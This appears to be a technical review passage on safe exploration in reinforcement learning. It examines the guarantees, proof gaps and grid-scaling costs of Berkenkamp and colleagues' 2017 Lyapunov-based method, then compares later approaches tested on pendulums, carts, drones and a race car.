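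The proof relies on the accepted set never shrinking. While the set stays the same, the algorithm keeps measuring the most uncertain pair in it. The sum of the squared widths of the measured intervals has a bound that depends on β_n² γ_n, where γ_n is the information capacity. If this bound grows more slowly than n, the widest interval must eventually fall below ε. From then on, the algorithm's estimates over the set are at least as precise as the oracle's, so if the oracle could add a pair, the algorithm would add one too. The grid contains finitely many pairs, so the set must eventually stop growing, and at that point the oracle cannot add any more pairs.

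The region is therefore maximal only for the given Lyapunov function, grid, policy class and Lipschitz constants. The example system converges from any starting point on the line under u = −0.7x, but the algorithm cannot certify this because it checks only states between −1 and 1.

The proof gives a sufficient number of measurements, but with an inconsistency. In the printed theorem, n\* is the smallest number for which

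n\*/(β² γ) ≥ Cq(|R| + 1)/(L_v² ε²),

with β and γ taken at n\*. Here q is the number of state coordinates, |R| is the number of pairs the oracle could accept, and C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²) depends on the noise. The derivation in the appendix has L_v² in the numerator, which must be right: a steeper v turns the same uncertainty about the next state into a wider interval, so the learner needs more measurements.

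Either way, the bound is far too large to plan an experiment with. If the example has 100 grid states and 100 actions, all within the oracle's reach, with ε = 0.01 and noise σ = 0.1, the corrected formula gives a bound of nearly 700 million times β²γ measurements. Much of this comes from the proof, which allows for each long series of measurements adding only one new state-action pair. The theorem shows that safe exploration doesn't get stuck before the oracle does, but it gives no realistic estimate of how long exploration takes.

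### Whether the learner can get to the states it wants to measure

The second reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper, who recommended rejection, objected that a reinforcement learner cannot simply "sample" states and actions, because it may have to plan several steps ahead to reach the state to be measured. This is a problem for the rule that picks the most uncertain state-action pair, since the rule doesn't account for whether the system can reach that state.

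The published paper acknowledges that the rule "implicitly assumes that any state" in the certified region is reachable, and that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice. It treats the rule only as a statement of what exploration should achieve. Any strategy that reduces the largest uncertainty among the accepted pairs will work, provided that it returns control to the certified policy before an action could take the system out of the region.

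That answer works for safety, because the first two parts of Theorem 4 don't depend on which accepted pair the learner measures. It doesn't work for the comparison with the oracle. If the most uncertain pair is out of reach, its interval may stay wide, and the argument that the set must grow no longer holds. Even the scalar example has a version of this problem. With c = 0.64 and βσ = 0.05, the learner is not allowed to aim for any state beyond about 0.73, because the upper bound would exceed c, so it cannot deliberately visit the outermost strip of its certified region until the model improves. In a pendulum, a state near the edge that is moving inwards may be reachable only from states further out, where the learner is not allowed to go.

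The same reviewer asked whether a regret bound, which limits the total performance lost during learning, would be more useful than these theorems. Theorem 4 does not provide one. It bounds the number of measurements but not the steps needed to travel between them, and the idealised algorithm chooses its policy to maximise the size of the certified region, regardless of performance.

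## Running the method: the pendulum test and what later methods changed

The idealised method searches for the policy with the largest certifiable region. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead improved the policy's performance first, then worked out how large a region they could certify for it.

### The version that runs

Each round starts with gradient descent on the policy's parameters. The algorithm minimises the sum, over all grid states x, of

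r(x, π(x)) + ρJ(μ) + λ(U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ).

Here μ is the predicted next state, J estimates the total discounted cost from there, and U is the upper bound on v at the next state. The bracket is negative where the policy passes the grid check of Theorem 2 and positive where it fails. The weight λ was 1 in the experiment. Since L_Δv grows with the policy's Lipschitz constant, the penalty also discourages policies whose actions change abruptly between nearby states.

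A penalty is weaker than a constraint because the policy can still fail the check in some states if that lowers the cost enough in others. The algorithm therefore holds the new policy fixed and finds the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes the check. It then chooses an experiment and updates the model much as the idealised version does.

If the new region is smaller than the old one, the user can return to the old policy, which is still certified. The certificate holds for a policy paired with a Lyapunov function v, so a user who recomputes v for each policy has to store both. Switching is safe only when the state is inside the next policy's region. The user can wait for this, because the current policy brings the system towards the goal, which lies inside both regions.

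This version no longer has the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4. Gradient descent can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy has a much larger region, and more data will not necessarily help. Berkenkamp and colleagues also suggest trying only actions close to those the current policy would choose, since the policy changes little in each round. This saves measurements but provides little information about very different actions.

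The first reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper asked how the algorithm combines exploration with exploitation, since it seemed only to explore. The published version also only explores. The user can stop exploring at any time and run the latest certified policy for as long as they like, but the method has no rule for when to stop.

### The pendulum

The test task was to keep a simulated pendulum upright. Its angle ψ from the vertical follows

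ml²ψ̈ = mgl sin ψ − ηψ̇ + u,

with mass m, length l, gravity g, friction η and motor torque u. The motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it leans beyond a certain angle. The prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushes too weakly on the true pendulum and stabilises it only in a small region, so it served as the initial safe policy.

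A Gaussian process learned the errors of the prior model, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the value function as v and stored it as a piecewise-linear function on a triangulated grid, which let them check their assumptions about v quickly.

After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and lay inside the learned policy's true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the learned policy performed much better than the initial one. Berkenkamp and colleagues plotted the regions but did not state what share of the true region they had certified.

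Berkenkamp et al. tested their method only on the pendulum, apart from a one-dimensional illustration with 30 measurements. They reported no repeated runs and no hardware tests. We cannot tell from a single run without a fall whether the probability of failure is 5% or 0.1%.

### Two shortcuts and their effect on the guarantee

The first shortcut was to fix the confidence multiplier βₙ at 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. The theorems' probability of 1 − δ therefore does not apply to the pendulum run, and there is no other probability to use in its place. A confidence interval that misses the true dynamics does not necessarily cause a failure, because the Lipschitz margins leave some room for error, but nobody has worked out how much this helps.

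Their second shortcut was to use local Lipschitz constants for v instead of a single global one. The guarantee still holds as long as each local constant is valid for all the states that the check at that grid point has to allow for. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, v(x) = x² has a slope of up to 2 between −1 and 1, but at most 0.6 between 0.2 and 0.3, where the next state from x = 0.5 must lie. Using the local constant lowers the upper bound on v at that next state from 0.1625 to 0.0925, and the grid margin from 0.061 to about 0.023. With a perfect model and τ = 0.01, the radius of the gap around the goal where the check fails shrinks from 0.28 to about 0.07.

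### The cost of the grid

The theory measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates. A grid in d dimensions therefore needs a spacing of at most 2τ/d along each axis to put every state within τ of a grid point. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in every dimension takes about (d/τ)^d points. The table shows this number for τ = 0.01, along with the time to check every point once at a million points per second.

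| Dimensions | Grid points | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 27 million | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 26 billion | 7 hours |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 years |

The algorithm needs a new pass for every new policy. A pendulum has two state dimensions, a pendulum on a moving cart has four, and a drone flying in a vertical plane has six.

The third reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but wanted a more challenging test and a clear explanation of what prevents larger ones. The reviewer thought they had played down the problem by arguing that the policy can be computed offline, when the runtime could be exponential in the dimension. Berkenkamp and colleagues still make this argument in the published paper, but computing offline doesn't help if a pass takes centuries rather than hours. They also acknowledge that larger systems would need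 an adaptive grid.

An adaptive grid uses fewer points where v falls by a wide margin. In the one-dimensional example with a model error of 0.05, the check at x = 0.9 would pass with τ = 0.08, while the check at x = 0.47 needs τ of about 0.01. These reductions multiply across dimensions, but the grid must stay fine wherever the margin is small, so the number of points still grows exponentially with dimension.

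### Planning a way back instead of checking a grid

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, divide safe exploration methods into two groups. In the first, a safety filter checks each action of an ordinary learner and replaces unsafe ones, usually using human-designed constraints. In the second, the learner works out a safe policy and its safe region from data. They describe the 2017 method as representative of the second group.

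*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) keeps the Gaussian process but drops the grid. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2017 paper, and its pendulum test reuses that paper's flawed prior model and fixed multiplier of 2. It defines safety as keeping the state within fixed limits, such as the edges of a lane, and no longer requires the state to converge to a goal.

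Koller and colleagues use model predictive control, which chooses actions by repeatedly optimising a short predicted trajectory under constraints. For each planned step, the controller computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in, given the model's error bounds. All the ellipsoids must lie within the safety limits, and the last must lie inside a known safe set, where a backup controller can take over. The controller applies the first action and plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that the system stays within the limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

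An ellipsoid in d dimensions takes only about d² numbers to describe, so computation no longer grows exponentially with d, but the controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A longer plan lets the system travel further from the safe set, but the ellipsoids grow with each step of the plan. On the pendulum, four-step plans yielded more information than shorter ones, while five-step plans made the controller too cautious.

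A preliminary 2018 version covered safe control without reinforcement learning and required the backup controller to keep the system inside the safe set. The 2019 version lets the system leave that set as long as it stays within the limits.

Koller and colleagues also tested their controller on a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target without dropping it or hitting the end of the rail. It makes two plans that share the first action, a short one for returning to safety and a longer one for performance. They compared it with a controller that had no return plan and only approximate safety constraints. They ran eight episodes in each setting and repeated this six times. Costs are for the final episode and exclude failed attempts.

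| Steps in performance plan | Failures without return plan | Cost | Failures with return plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With 15 steps, the return plan prevented every failure with little loss of performance. With five, the controller was safe but barely did the task. If the 48 attempts per setting were independent, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Koller and colleagues also designed the backup controller from the true dynamics, which a real user would not know. Their theorem covers only safety and does not ensure that the controller ever learns enough to do the task well.

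### Checking only the current state

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) avoids long plans because the uncertainty that accumulates over them can make a controller overly conservative. At each step, its controller looks for an action that makes a quadratic Lyapunov function decrease even in the worst case and is as close as possible to the action a standard linear controller would take. This search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

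In simulation, the new method kept two systems within their limits. On a two-dimensional system, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds. In a model of three connected water tanks, the levels stayed between the limits of 45% and 87% for about 2,000 seconds, while a controller without the safety check let one tank fall to 44.8%.

In the first three rounds on the two-dimensional system, however, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test points contained only 37%. The system stayed safe even though the model was badly overconfident, so staying safe in simulation is poor evidence that the error bounds are right. Tonini and colleagues warn that safety depends critically on these bounds and recommend checking them regularly.

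Their theorem also has a gap similar to the one around the goal in the 2017 method. It states that the system stays in the set of states where some action gives the required decrease in v. But v is already zero at the goal, so no action there can achieve the decrease plus the margin for discretisation error, and the goal lies outside the set. A decrease in v also doesn't guarantee that the system stays in a set unless that set is a level set of v. When no action meets the decrease condition, the controller relaxes the condition at a penalty, and the theorem no longer applies.

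### Doing without a Lyapunov function

Yang and colleagues work with sets of possible next states instead of certifying level sets of v. For each state and action, their model lists every next state that prior knowledge allows. The algorithm finds all state-action pairs from which the system can stay within its limits forever, even if the worst listed state always occurs. It collects data from these pairs and deletes any listed state that contradicts the data or the assumed Lipschitz constant. It repeats these steps until neither the set of safe pairs nor the model changes, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

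They argue that earlier methods, including the 2017 one, leave open whether exploration can reach the largest possible safe zone. Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper does answer this, but only relative to the paper's oracle. The equilibrium is also relative, because it depends on the initial model and the assumed Lipschitz constant.

Yang and colleagues tested three simulated systems on coarse grids and compared the final safe zone with the largest one possible under the true dynamics. The algorithm recovered all of that largest zone for a simple moving mass, 52% for a pendulum and 96% for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, with no violations. For the pendulum, they suggest that either the rest was impossible to reach safely or their approximate deletion step missed it.

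The moving mass example also shows how much the result depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant. The true value was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, the algorithm still recovered the whole zone, but with 2.00 it recovered about 1%. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value, but a user who doesn't know the true value cannot tell when to stop.

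Their method still scales poorly. Exact deletion is computationally intractable in general, and the approximate version's running time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The pendulum grid had 3,087 pairs and the vehicle grid about 36,000. They propose using neural networks for larger systems but did not test this.

### Learning on the way to an uncertain state

The 2017 exploration rule assumes that the learner can reach any state it selects to measure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. Its controller plans a route that is safe under every model consistent with the data and that reaches a very uncertain state under at least one of them. If the system follows the route, it measures that state. If it strays far from the route, that model must have been wrong somewhere along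 the way, and the measurements there are also informative.

To make this precise, suppose the model predicts each step to within ε, random noise adds at most η̃ per step, and the system under the policy has Lipschitz constant L. After h steps, the planned and true trajectories can differ by at most

(ε + η̃)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

A larger difference means that the model's error exceeded ε at some point. The bound grows quickly when L is above 1. For L = 1.5 and 20 steps, the sum is about 6,600. For such systems, the theory therefore requires very accurate models or short plans.

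Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system always stays within its limits, never needs a reset, and after finitely many rounds has a policy close to the best that safe exploration can reach over a fixed planning horizon. Unlike the 2017 analysis, the proof allows bounded noise in the dynamics. It still requires a known complexity bound and a starting safe set, and the controller must be able to steer between any two states in that set. The near-optimality result also assumes that the model is already accurate there.

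The simulations covered a drone with a six-dimensional state in disturbed air and a racing car with a four-dimensional state, with ten random seeds each. Regret here means the accumulated difference in position from a controller that knew the true dynamics. The method's regret was about ten times lower than that of a controller that did not learn, or of one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Planning took about 32 milliseconds for the car. The software approximates the set of all consistent models with a finite number of samples.

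### A test on a real car

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such sampling into their theorem. Their algorithm draws M possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it satisfies a slightly tightened safety limit under every one of them. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably close to the truth. For a d-dimensional state and complexity bound B, they require

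M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ grows as the required closeness increases. Even with φ set to zero, a two-dimensional system with δ = 0.05 needs about 160 samples for B = 2 and 27 million for B = 4. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, and report that far fewer samples work in practice.

Their safety guarantee is weaker than the 2017 one in that it limits the expected total cost of each episode, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash occasionally. The method also needs a reset after each episode. However, it allows random disturbances and ends with a policy close to the best that safe exploration can reach.

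In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum with and without a cart, the algorithm stayed within the safety limit in every round across five random seeds. A version that checked only the model's average prediction violated the limit in both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues then ran the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, choosing actions 60 times per second. The controls and sensors had delays, so they also gave the policy the last five measurements, for a total of 45 inputs. They first trained it on recorded drives and then let it learn on the car. Over three random seeds, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the safety limit, measured by the kinetic energy lost in collisions. A version that used only the average estimate lost more kinetic energy in collisions. However, the car's model was an ensemble of neural networks, and the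 theorem covers only Gaussian processes.
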